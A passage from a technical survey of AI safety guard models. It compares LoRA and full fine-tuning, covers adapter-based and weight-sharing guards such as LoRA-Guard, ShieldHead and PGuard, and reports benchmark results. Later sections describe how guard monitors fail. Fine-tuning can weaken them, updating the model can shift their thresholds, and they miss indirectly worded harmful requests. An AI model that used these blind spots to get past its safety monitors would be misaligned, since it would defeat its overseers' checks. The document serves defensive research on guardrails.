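| Query matrix, 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 |
| Key matrix, 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 32 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 163,840 |
| One layer | 20,971,520 | 425,984 |
| All 32 layers | 671,088,640 | 13,631,488 |

The adapter has about 13.6 million trainable parameters, or 0.17% of the model. Adapting all the attention and feed-forward matrices at rank 16 would take about 42 million, or 0.5%.

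Low-rank adapters mainly save training memory. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps a gradient and two running averages for every number it trains. At two bytes per number, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes for its weights and another 48 for the gradients and averages. With the adapter above, the weights still take 16 gigabytes, but the gradients and averages take only about 82 megabytes. Both methods also need memory for intermediate results, and full fine-tuning often needs more than the 48 gigabytes because developers store the averages at higher precision. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

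The gain in speed is smaller because every training step still runs the text through the whole model. On GPT-3, LoRA processed about a third more tokens per second than full fine-tuning.

Adapters also take up less storage. Each fully fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model is 16 gigabytes, while each adapter is 27 megabytes and all the adapters can share one copy of the backbone.

A trained adapter doesn't have to slow the guard down. The developer can compute W + (α/r)AB once and store the result in place of W. This merged matrix is the same size as the original, so the model needs the same amount of computation as before. An older kind of adapter added extra layers that the model had to run in sequence. Hu and colleagues found that these layers slowed a small GPT-2 model by 21% to 30% when it processed one short text at a time.

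### Does LoRA cost accuracy?

*Shieldstral* reports the most direct test on a current guard. Mistral trained the same 3-billion-parameter backbone with low-rank adapters and with full fine-tuning, then compared F1 on two validation sets.

| Validation set | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| Fine-grained policies | 84.4 | 83.9 |

LoRA was slightly worse on the first set and slightly better on the second, and Mistral chose it because it takes fewer resources to train. Reassuringly, the low-rank correction had enough capacity for tens of millions of examples, which might not have been expected. But the test covered only one backbone and one recipe, with a single score for each method. Repeat runs with different random seeds could easily differ by half a point, so the test can rule out a large loss from using LoRA but can't show which method is better.

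Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, ran a much more careful comparison and found that LoRA can do worse than full fine-tuning. They trained two 400-million-parameter models on 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0: an encoder, which reads the whole text at once, and a decoder, which reads from left to right as chat models do. LoRA used rank 16 on every attention and feed-forward matrix and trained about 8 million parameters, compared with 396 million for full fine-tuning. Most versions had 15 runs. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe prompts the guard flags and the share of safe prompts it passes.

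| Model and output | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification head | Standard | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Decoder, classification head | Standard | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Decoder, verdict word | Standard | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Decoder, verdict word and reason | Standard | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| Encoder, classification head | Tuned | 84.4 | 84.1 |

With standard learning rates from earlier research, LoRA scored two to three points below full fine-tuning in the first three rows. The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder and found LoRA far more sensitive to the rate. Its validation score was between 86.3 and 86.9 at the lower rates, 83.6 at the standard rate and 68.0 at five times the standard rate. Full fine-tuning never fell below 83.2. With the best rate for each method, the gap on the encoder disappeared.

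The scaling factor may explain part of this. Alderete and colleagues divided α by the square root of r, which gave a factor of 16 instead of the usual formula's 4. A larger factor acts much like a higher learning rate, so a standard rate may have been too high for this setup. A team that copies a rate from one LoRA recipe and a scaling rule from another could make the same mistake without noticing.

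Most guards are decoders, but the researchers did not run the full search on their decoder. Halving LoRA's learning rate raised the verdict-word version by 1.7 points, which would leave it about one point behind full fine-tuning at its standard rate. More tuning would probably narrow the remaining gap, but nobody has shown this for this model.

At the standard rates, the encoder did worse with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, by two points on the familiar Aegis test and by more on some unfamiliar prompts. With LoRA, it scored 63.8 on a set of synthetic jailbreaks, against 69.6 with full fine-tuning, and it wrongly flagged 38% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, against 27%. For the decoders trained without reasons, LoRA trailed by 2.0 points on the jailbreaks, slightly less than on Aegis.

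In earlier research outside safety, LoRA was also slightly behind full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues review a 2022 study by Chen and others, who used the same training procedure for both methods and found LoRA 0.7 to 1.9 points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. They also cite a 2023 study by Dettmers and others, in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama model matched full fine-tuning when LoRA adapted every layer's matrices, but not when it adapted only the query and value matrices. This suggests that the two attention matrices Elesedy and colleagues adapted may be too few. Hu and colleagues' original results favored LoRA by 0.1 to 0.8 points on average across three encoders, but they took at least some of their full fine-tuning scores from other people's papers.

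On this evidence, a guard trained with LoRA scores zero to about three points lower on familiar data than one trained with full fine-tuning. A poorly chosen learning rate can lower the score by more than that.

### A reason after the verdict

The fourth row of the table is the exception, because LoRA caught up there without any tuning. Alderete and colleagues trained the decoder to write its verdict and then a one-sentence reason, which a larger model had written for each training prompt. This raised LoRA's score by 4.0 points and full fine-tuning's by 1.3. Since the reason comes after the verdict, an operator could stop the guard after the first word without affecting the verdict.

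To find out why this helps, the researchers replaced the reasons in LoRA's training data. A fixed sentence of average length produced no gain, so the benefit doesn't come from having more text to learn. Reasons written for other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the gain, and reasons from prompts with any label kept 42%. The rest of the gain comes from the content of the matching reason. It's less clear why mismatched reasons help at all. It may be because the model soon memorized the fixed sentence and then had almost nothing more to learn from it, while the varied reasons kept providing a training signal until the end.

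Some of the 4.0 points may come from poor tuning of the verdict-only baseline, which improved at a lower learning rate. The researchers did not retrain the version with reasons at that rate. The method still takes little effort to try, because it adds work only during training.

### The Roblox recipe

Roblox, the gaming platform, published a fairly complete LoRA recipe in December 2025. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, describe how they built Roblox Guard 1.0:

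| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Backbone | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Adapter rank | 16 |
| Training examples | 384,233 |
| Passes through the data | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 8 per GPU |
| Longest input | 2,408 tokens |
| Hardware | One machine with eight A100 GPUs |

About 210,000 of the examples come from the Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails collections. The other 174,000 are synthetic. One language model used Roblox's policies to generate prompts designed to provoke violations, three others generated replies, and other models labeled the results. About two thirds of all the examples include written reasoning. The developers varied the order of the reasoning, label and category so that the guard would not depend on one output format.

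The table gives F1 for the finished guard, for a version trained without the synthetic examples, and for two other guards.

| Test | Roblox Guard | Without synthetic data | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 87.9 | 86.2 | 77.3 | 81.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.3 | 49.2 | 79.4 | 72.1 |
| ToxicChat | 79.1 | 74.8 | 50.9 | 70.8 |
| XSTest | 86.4 | 77.1 | 88.3 | 94.4 |
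| BeaverTails replies | 87.3 | 85.3 | 69.7 | 84.4 |
| WildGuardTest replies | 80.6 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 75.4 |
| Roblox's own test | 79.6 | 20.3 | 3.5 | 15.1 |

Roblox Guard's most impressive result is on ToxicChat, where it beat all six models it was compared with, even though it was not trained on that dataset. Three of the other tests come from the same collections as its training data. Roblox Guard came last of the seven models on OpenAI Moderation and second to last on XSTest.

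The guard scored 79.6 on Roblox's own test, which has 2,872 examples and covers rules that few other companies need, such as bans on soliciting donations or directing players to other platforms. It did well because it had trained on these rules, although Nandwana and colleagues treat the score as evidence that it adapts to new ones. The synthetic training examples were written from Roblox's policies, and without them the same backbone with the same LoRA settings scored 20.3. GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 66.3.

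The written reasoning had less effect than the synthetic data. Removing the reasoning lowered the average over all 13 of Roblox's tests by about one point, but raised F1 on Roblox's own test from 79.6 to 82.3. The results show that a rank-16 adapter can produce a competitive guard, but the developers did not train a fully fine-tuned version, so it is unclear whether updating all the weights would have worked better.

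### Several adapters on one backbone

Because adapters are small, an operator can keep one backbone in memory and switch between several guards. For example, Ghosh and colleagues trained the strict and permissive Aegis guards as LoRA adapters on Llama Guard, an existing guard already trained on the verdict format and Meta's six categories. An operator could load Llama Guard once and use the strict adapter for a children's product and the permissive one for a research tool. Separate adapters make more sense when the products have different rules, not just stricter or looser versions of the same rules.

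A merged backbone contains one adapter's correction, so it can't process messages for two different guards in the same batch. If the adapters stay separate, the software can pick one for each message, but it has to do extra multiplications every time, which merging avoids.

Liang and Liao (2026), in *LS-Guard*, use several adapters to fit the guard to the chat model it protects, because one chat model may refuse a request that another answers with dangerous instructions. They sent malicious prompts to six chat models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B, and had three language models label the replies. They then trained one central adapter on all the data and one specific adapter for each chat model. The backbone is Llama 3 8B Instruct, and every adapter has rank 16.

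When the guard checks a message, each adapted matrix computes

Wx + γ × (central correction) + (1 − γ) × (specific correction)

where γ sets the balance between the two. Performance peaked at a γ of about 0.7, which gives the central adapter more than twice the weight of the specific one. During training, one penalty discourages the adapters from learning overlapping corrections, and another keeps the central adapter close to its starting point. If the operator replaces one of the chat models, only that model's adapter needs retraining. All seven adapters together come to roughly 290 million numbers, less than 4% of the backbone.

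| F1 when guarding | Both adapters | Central only | Specific only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.890 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.883 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.876 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.960 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.978 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.974 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Adding the specific adapter to the central one raised F1 by about two points on average. Liang and Liao credit this to what the specific adapters learned about each chat model. The gain could also come from added capacity, since two rank-16 adapters have twice the capacity of one. They don't report results for a single shared adapter of rank 32, which would have tested this.

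LS-Guard also has only a small lead over simpler guards. It had the best F1 for four of the six chat models, and for three of those four it beat an Aegis guard by 0.003. The Aegis guard did better on Claude's replies, with 0.969 against 0.960. An operator with one or two chat models would probably gain little from this design.

### Customizing a finished guard

Many teams will start from a finished guard, as Ghosh and colleagues did, and train it further for their own product. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (May 2026), Hossain, Puppala and colleagues tested whether this can damage the guard even when the new data is harmless. They trained three guards for three passes each on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They used rank-8 adapters on a compressed copy of each backbone. Before and after this training, they gave each guard 20 harmful prompts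 and searched its output for keywords that signal a refusal.

| Guard | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% |

IBM's Granite Guardian stopped refusing, and none of its outputs fitted the study's categories of refusing or complying. But refusal is a strange measure for a guard, whose job is to output a label. Before the training that was supposed to harm it, Llama Guard refused only 5% of the prompts, presumably because it answers "unsafe" and a category code. Its refusal rate rose afterward. The study used 20 prompts, so each one changes the rate by five percentage points.

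In a second test, on four public collections of harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3 judged WildGuard's outputs. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after the Alpaca training. The researchers also added a penalty on changes to the internal features that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. With this penalty, the share fell to 3.6%, and Granite Guardian's refusal rate recovered to 75%.

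A team is more likely to train a guard on a few thousand ordinary customer messages, all correctly labeled safe, than on Alpaca, which teaches a model to answer questions instead of judging them. Training only on safe messages is also a mistake, because the guard can lower its training loss by answering "safe" to everything. A team that customizes a guard should therefore mix in unsafe examples, including kinds of harm its users rarely mention, and rerun the guard's original tests afterward.

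Further training does not always do this kind of damage. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard, built on a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, that uses LoRA to learn new jailbreaks after release. When a prompt's internal features lie far from those of the training data, the system treats it as a possible new attack and updates the adapter. After a series of such updates, the guard's median F1 on familiar prompts was 85%, having varied by only about 0.4 points throughout. The guard probably forgot so little because the updates trained it further on its original task.

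Freezing the backbone did not prevent damage to the guards in Hossain and colleagues' study, because the adapter's correction applies to every message, including those unlike its training data. But freezing does make the damage easy to undo, since removing the adapter restores the original guard exactly if the team has kept the adapter in a separate file.

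## Guards that share the chat model's own weights

Keeping an adapter in a separate file also lets an operator run a chatbot and its guard on one copy of the weights. Running Llama 3.1 8B as the chatbot and Llama Guard 3 8B as a separate guard takes about 32 gigabytes of memory for weights, half of it for the guard. A guard that shares the chat model's weights adds only a small trained part to a network already in memory. Saving memory matters most on phones, and Elesedy and colleagues at Samsung designed LoRA-Guard for such devices.

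### One network with two outputs

LoRA-Guard adds low-rank adapters to the chat model's layers. It also adds a guard head alongside the language head, which produces a next-token logit for each token in the vocabulary. The guard head is much smaller, with one output for "unsafe" and one for each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, LoRA-Guard's training set.

The tiger exchange would go through the system like this:

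1. With the adapters off, the chat model reads the question about buying a tiger, and the language head writes the reply.
2. The software joins the question and the reply into one text.
3. The software turns the adapters on and runs this text through the layers from the beginning. Each adapted matrix now applies W plus its low-rank correction instead of W alone.
4. The guard head turns the result into a probability that the exchange is unsafe, and the software releases the reply if the probability is below the threshold.
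5. The software turns the adapters off again before the next message.

This training can't make the chat model worse, because it changes only the adapters and the guard head. With the adapters off, the model uses its original matrices W and its original language head, so the same conversation produces the same logits as before, as long as nobody has merged the adapters into W. Elesedy and colleagues contrast their design with Self-Guard, an earlier method that fine-tunes the chat model to tag its own replies and could therefore make it forget other skills. Their guard can still make the product worse for users, because a false alarm blocks a good reply.

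LoRA-Guard saves memory but little computation. Its adapters change the attention calculations from the first layer onward, so the guard can't reuse the chat model's earlier computations. To check a 500-token prompt and a 500-token reply, it has to run all 1,000 tokens through the full network again, which takes about as much computation as a separate guard of the same size. Elesedy and colleagues measure the overhead in parameters, not in seconds.

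### What the adapters add

The researchers built LoRA-Guard on Llama chat models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They also tested the same models with two methods that need less training: asking the chat model whether the exchange was harmful, and training the guard head without adapters. The ranges in the table cover the three model sizes, and all scores are for BeaverTails.

| Method | Extra parameters | AUPRC | F1 | FPR |
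|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the chat model | None | Not given | 0.62–0.72 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Guard head only | 29,000–57,000 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.30–0.38 |
| Guard head and adapters | 3–14 million | 0.94–0.95 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B, fine-tuned on BeaverTails | 8 billion | Not given | 0.85 | 0.10 |

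(The paper rounds the largest adapter to 10 million parameters.)

The comparison with Llama Guard 3 favors LoRA-Guard because only LoRA-Guard was trained on BeaverTails. The guard in the last row is a fairer comparison, although it used a different split of the data. LoRA-Guard's F1 and FPR are both slightly higher than that guard's, so the two are about equally good, but LoRA-Guard adds several hundred times fewer parameters.

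Asking the chat model worked less well than flagging every pair as unsafe. About 57% of the pairs are unsafe, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.73, higher than any of the three models scored. The 3-billion-parameter model nearly did this, flagging 99% of the safe pairs. The researchers counted any answer other than a clear yes or no as "unsafe", including 45% of the smallest model's answers. These were small models from 2024 answering a one-line question, so their results should not be generalized to all chat models. Newer ones can do far better, as Gemma 4 26B did in Capital One's tests.

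Training the head alone recovered most of the accuracy. Adding the adapters raised F1 by another two to four points and roughly halved the FPR. Recall also fell, so some of the drop in FPR comes from a stricter threshold, but AUPRC rose by two or three points, so the adapters improved the ranking too. The head-only result is arguably more useful, because it means that a frozen chat model's hidden states already separate most safe exchanges from unsafe ones, and that a layer with fewer than 60,000 weights can classify them without running the network again.

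### Two tests LoRA-Guard failed

LoRA-Guard did much worse on text unlike its training data.

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation, AUPRC | Recall | FPR | ToxicChat, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard 1B | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| LoRA-Guard 3B | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| LoRA-Guard 8B | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
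| OpenAI's moderation API | | | | 0.63 |

On the OpenAI Moderation set, LoRA-Guard wrongly flagged about half of the safe texts. Elesedy and colleagues think this is probably because BeaverTails' labels set a low bar for calling a text unsafe, and they suggest training on other data. LoRA-Guard's recall doesn't fit that explanation. A guard with a low bar should also flag more unsafe texts, but LoRA-Guard caught only a little over half of them, while Llama Guard 3 caught about 80%.

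The smallest LoRA-Guard's reported FPR of 0.52 is also doubtful. Llama Guard 3's figures imply that about 61% of the texts in this version of the test are unsafe. With that mix, the smallest LoRA-Guard's precision of 0.82 and recall of 0.54 would give an FPR of about 0.19. Either the reported rate is wrong or the researchers scored the two families of guards on different texts. The low recall is a weakness in either case.

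Elesedy and colleagues suggest that a large distribution shift explains their guard's poor results on ToxicChat. They think its real chat messages differ too much from the provocative questions in BeaverTails. Llama Guard 3 did just as badly, and they expect that its training data resembles BeaverTails. Many ToxicChat examples pair a toxic prompt with a refusal, so they also tried scoring the prompts alone, which helped only slightly. Removing the jailbreaks did not help.

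The first version of the paper has better evidence for this account. There, Elesedy and colleagues trained LoRA-Guard on ToxicChat, using three other Llama-type chat models, and its AUPRC on the ToxicChat test was 0.88 to 0.91. The same design can evidently handle such messages when it is trained on similar ones. Guards trained on the OpenAI set scored only 0.19 to 0.39 on ToxicChat. Guards trained on ToxicChat scored 0.79 to 0.81 on the OpenAI set, nearly matching the 0.82 or 0.83 scored by guards trained on that set. One possible reason for the difference is that ToxicChat covers most of the harms in the OpenAI set and adds others, including jailbreaks.

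### ShieldHead reads the last layer

LoRA-Guard's scores are two years old, and later designs have mostly dropped the adapters. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small network to the chat model's last layer, next to the language head. At each token, this network scores the text so far using the same hidden state that the language head uses to choose the next token. The chat model has already computed that state, so it doesn't have to run again.

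The researchers trained ShieldHead on the prompt-reply pairs in WildGuard's training data. They retrained WildGuard, a separate and fully trained guard, on ShieldHead's backbone, so the first two rows below are close to a controlled comparison. The averages cover three sets of prompts and two sets of replies.

| Guard | Backbone | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldHead | Gemma 2 9B | 79.3 | 84.3 |
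| WildGuard, retrained | Gemma 2 9B | 77.1 | 82.9 |
| WildGuard, original | Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 84.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.1 | 81.5 |

ShieldHead's lead over the retrained WildGuard on replies comes entirely from SafeRLHF, where it scored 4.7 points higher. On the other set, BeaverTails, it scored 2 points lower. Still, a head on a frozen chat model did at least as well overall as a separate guard with billions of trained weights.

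With Llama 3.1 8B as the chat model, a five-layer ShieldHead scored about five points higher than a single-layer one on both prompts and replies. The five-layer version has about 3.3% as many trainable parameters as the whole model, which is far more than LoRA-Guard's adapters. Xuan and colleagues put the whole system at about 1.1% of Llama Guard's parameters, or roughly 80 million. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 48 milliseconds to write a token, and ShieldHead took 0.4 milliseconds to score it.

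### PGuard reads several layers

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the idea, which Alibaba released in November 2026. PGuard reads the hidden states entering three of the chat model's layers, because the clearest signs of harm appear at different depths for different texts. At each token, a small gate weights the three states and adds them together. The simplest version of PGuard classifies that sum directly. Two others first combine it with a running summary of the earlier tokens, one using moving averages and the other a small recurrent network. The chat model stays frozen in all three versions.

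On Qwen3 8B, the running summary raised average F1 on replies from 81.5 to as much as 85.8. Qwen3Guard uses the same backbone, so the table shows how a shared guard compares with two separate ones.

| Guard, all on Qwen3 8B | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|
| PGuard with moving averages | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 81.4 | 86.6 |

These results are close, and the set-up favored PGuard. Its developers tuned a separate threshold for each harm category on validation data, but ran Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, which lowers its ToxicChat score by many points. However, they trained PGuard on about 229,000 text examples, a fifth of Qwen3Guard-Gen's total. The best separate guard in the comparison, YuFeng-XGuard, scored 83.3 on prompts and 88.1 on replies.

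PGuard can raise more false alarms than the separate guards on safe prompts that look dangerous. On two sets of these prompts, the separate guards flagged 4% to 10%. The PGuard version in the table flagged about 6% on average, but the other five versions on 8- and 9-billion-parameter models flagged 14% to 16%. On ordinary requests and public chat logs, PGuard flagged 4% to 5% of prompts, about the same as the separate guards.

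PGuard's weights take up between 0.03 and 0.41 gibibytes per GPU (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte). The version with moving averages also needs up to 2.7 gibibytes of temporary working memory, so an operator has to set aside more memory than the weights alone require. In its developers' tests with eight requests running at once, PGuard increased the wait for the first token by at most 3.6% and the time per token after that by at most 3.1%.

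Much of the engineering went into keeping this overhead low. The first working versions reduced the chat model's output by 2.4% to 5.3%. The guard's own arithmetic was trivial, and the slowdown came partly from the GPU having to launch many tiny operations and wait for scores to be copied. The developers merged operations, moved the copying into the background and skipped the scoring step at most tokens. On a fully loaded GPU, text monitoring with the recurrent version then used 3.6% more computing resources than running the chat model alone. Adding a large separate guard raised the total to as much as 2.7 times what the chat model used alone.

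### The case for sharing

The argument for sharing weights is that a separate guard uses a lot of memory and computing, and that the chat model's existing language ability is good enough to detect harmful text.

*PGuard*'s measurements support the claim that sharing weights saves memory, but only in comparison with large guards. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate guard with 0.3 billion parameters, whose weights need about 0.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its average F1 on prompts was 87.7, against 89.4 for the best of six guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For an operator who can use a guard that small, sharing weights would save only about 0.6 gigabytes. The relative saving also depends on the size of the chat model. An 8-billion-parameter guard adds only 7% to the roughly 244 gigabytes that a 122-billion-parameter chat model needs, while on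 a phone, adding a 1-billion-parameter guard to a chat model of the same size doubles the total.

A separate guard doesn't have to delay replies either, since a streaming guard like the one in *HaloGuard 2.0* can run alongside the chat model. It does need its own computing power, which sharing the chat model's weights would save. That saving matters to a company with heavy traffic but not much to a small one.

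Good evidence supports the claim about understanding. LoRA-Guard's head-only version achieved most of the performance with a single layer, ShieldHead matched a fully trained guard on the same backbone, and PGuard came close to Qwen3Guard with a fifth of the data. These results cover only harms that public datasets label. *PGuard* acknowledges that its method can work only if the chat model's hidden states contain a sign of the harm, and names elaborate role-play as a case where they might not.

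### The case against

A shared guard needs access to the chat model's weights, or at least to its hidden states, so operators who rent a chat model through an API cannot use one. The companies that own the models do have this access. According to *PGuard*, Anthropic uses probes (small classifiers on the model's hidden states) to select traffic for a larger classifier, and Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini pass on less than 10% of traffic.

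Sharing also makes it harder to use written policies. LoRA-Guard enforces the categories it learned from BeaverTails, and changing them means retraining. In principle, its developers could train it to read a policy, because it processes the text separately from the chat. ShieldHead and PGuard have no separate run, so any policy they read would have to be in the chatbot's own prompt, where it might change the replies. PGuard instead lets operators set a threshold and a response for each category.

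Critics also object that every new chat model needs a new guard. They are right about a switch to a different model, because its hidden states have a different meaning and often a different length. *PGuard* reports that even a new model from the same family requires choosing the layers again and retraining. This work may take little compute, though. Training ShieldHead on Llama 3.1 8B took less than an hour on four GPUs, once the labeled data existed.

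It is less clear whether a guard still works after an update to the same chat model. Shire and Kim (2026) tested this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to recognize harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of safe prompts, and then replaced the chat model with a later release without changing the probe. They ran 18 such tests on 16 public updates.

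The probes still ranked harmful prompts above safe ones almost as well as before. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, no score moved by more than 0.006. But the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, which were mostly updates from a base model to its chat version. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The other nine tests were mostly updates of models already tuned for chat, which is closer to what an operator would face. The rate doubled in two of these. In another, it fell by more than half, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 74% to 37%.

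Both things can happen at once because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores of safe prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them sits 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations keeps the order the same, but the threshold is now 1.03 standard deviations above the new average and flags 15% of safe prompts.

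Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored safe prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold at the top 1% of scores, which brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine tests of the first group. Updating a chat model may therefore require only a new threshold rather than a new guard. But the guards they tested were simple probes that judged prompts, and the result may not carry over to LoRA-Guard's adapters or to guards that judge replies token by token.

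The most serious objection is that the guard may fail on the same requests as the chat model. If the chat model answers a dangerous request because it doesn't detect the danger, a guard that reads the same hidden states could miss it too. The guard would then work best on requests the chat model was going to refuse anyway.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with 647 harmful requests, each in three versions that differ in how openly they state their aim. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then set every guard to flag 1% of ordinary prompts and measured its recall separately on the indirect versions that Gemma refused and those it answered.

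| Guard | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on Gemma | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe on Gemma | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard on Gemma | 66% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% |

Latent Guard compares Gemma's hidden states with the average states for harmful and harmless prompts. It and the two other guards that read these states caught harmful requests about three times as often when Gemma refused them as when it answered them. Karne also found that the part of the hidden state that tracks harm gave much lower readings for the requests Gemma answered. This probably explains the difference, because a guard that relies on those readings will tend to miss the same requests.

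However, every separate guard had the same weakness to some degree, and it was worse in Llama Guard 3 than in the probes. A guard with its own weights can still share the chat model's weakness, probably because both learn to associate harm with blunt wording. Running two guards together helped little. Karne tested pairs that flagged a request if either guard flagged it, and none beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

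*What Do Compliance Detectors Read? (2026)* reports a related weakness in regulatory compliance checks. Scores based on a model's hidden states tracked how risky the text seemed overall, not whether it broke the rule in question.

It is unclear how much of the gap in Karne's table comes from sharing weights, because the two probes were trained on 3,000 prompts and WildGuard on far more examples from the same collection. A cleaner test would train identical heads on Gemma and on an unrelated chat model, then compare which of Gemma's harmful answers each head misses.

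More varied training data can shrink the blind spot, at least in a separate guard. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, and its recall on the indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%. But false alarms on safe prompts with alarming words also rose, from 0.4% to 9.4% on XSTest. Karne did not try the same training on the probes. With the chat model frozen, training can change how a probe uses the model's hidden states, but it can't add a distinction that those states lack.

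## Choosing the backbone: family, size and starting checkpoint

A guard that shares weights with the chat model it protects, such as PGuard, uses that model as its backbone. Developers of a separate guard have to choose a model family, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and a model size. They also have to choose whether to start training from a base checkpoint (saved after pretraining), an instruct checkpoint (saved after the model has also learned to follow instructions), or an existing guard.

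The table groups well-known guards by backbone family. Most of the entries come from *TRACE*, and Qwen (2025) confirms the backbone of its own guard. *CHILLGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Chinese text. OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) covers NVIDIA's guard from June 2026, and Featherless' *SGuard ContentFilter 2B v1* covers one from Samsung SDS.

| Guard | Year | Backbone | Billions of parameters |
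|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | Llama 2 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 8 and 1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down | 12 |
| NemotronGuard | 2025 | Llama 3.1 | 8 |
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | Gemma 2 | 2, 9 and 27 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 2026 | Gemma 3 | 4 |
| PolyGuard | 2025 | Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 and 7 |
| Octopus | 2026 | Qwen 2.5 | 14 |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | Qwen3 | 0.6, 4 and 8 |
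| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | Qwen3 | 0.6 and 8 |
| CHILLGuard | 2026 | Qwen3 | 1.7 |
| WildGuard | 2024 | Mistral v0.3 | 7 |
| Shieldstral | 2026 | Ministral 3B | 3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | gpt-oss | 20 and 120 |
| SGuard-ContentFilter | 2025 | Granite | 2 |

All of these are chat-style models that read from left to right, though some guards use encoders instead.

Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba all built guards on their own models, so the choices in the table reflect who owns each model family more than which family makes the best guards. NVIDIA has used other companies' models, first Llama and then Gemma. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* (2026) reports choosing the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 because it best balanced low memory use with strong performance.

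### Eighteen guards on TRACE

*TRACE*, published in August 2026 by researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, compares 18 guards on prompts, replies and reasoning traces. A reasoning trace is the working that some chat models write before they answer, and it can be dangerous even when the reply is not. In one example, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model describes ways to do so in its trace, then refuses in its reply.

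The unsafe prompts come from the S-Eval collection and the safe ones from real chat logs. Four small chat models answered both sets: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B, and a copy of each edited to suppress refusals. Three large models then labeled 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and reply by majority vote. The table gives F1 for most of the guards, with arrows from smaller to larger versions.

| Guard | Billions of parameters | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Replies |
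|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 0.5 → 7 | 83.5 → 91.2 | 65.9 → 82.6 | 68.7 → 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 → 4 → 8 | 85.5 → 88.3 → 88.4 | 71.8 → 72.0 → 75.7 | 81.5 → 83.1 → 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 → 8 | 88.2 → 88.3 | 76.6 → 84.3 | 81.7 → 86.1 |
| Octopus | 14 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
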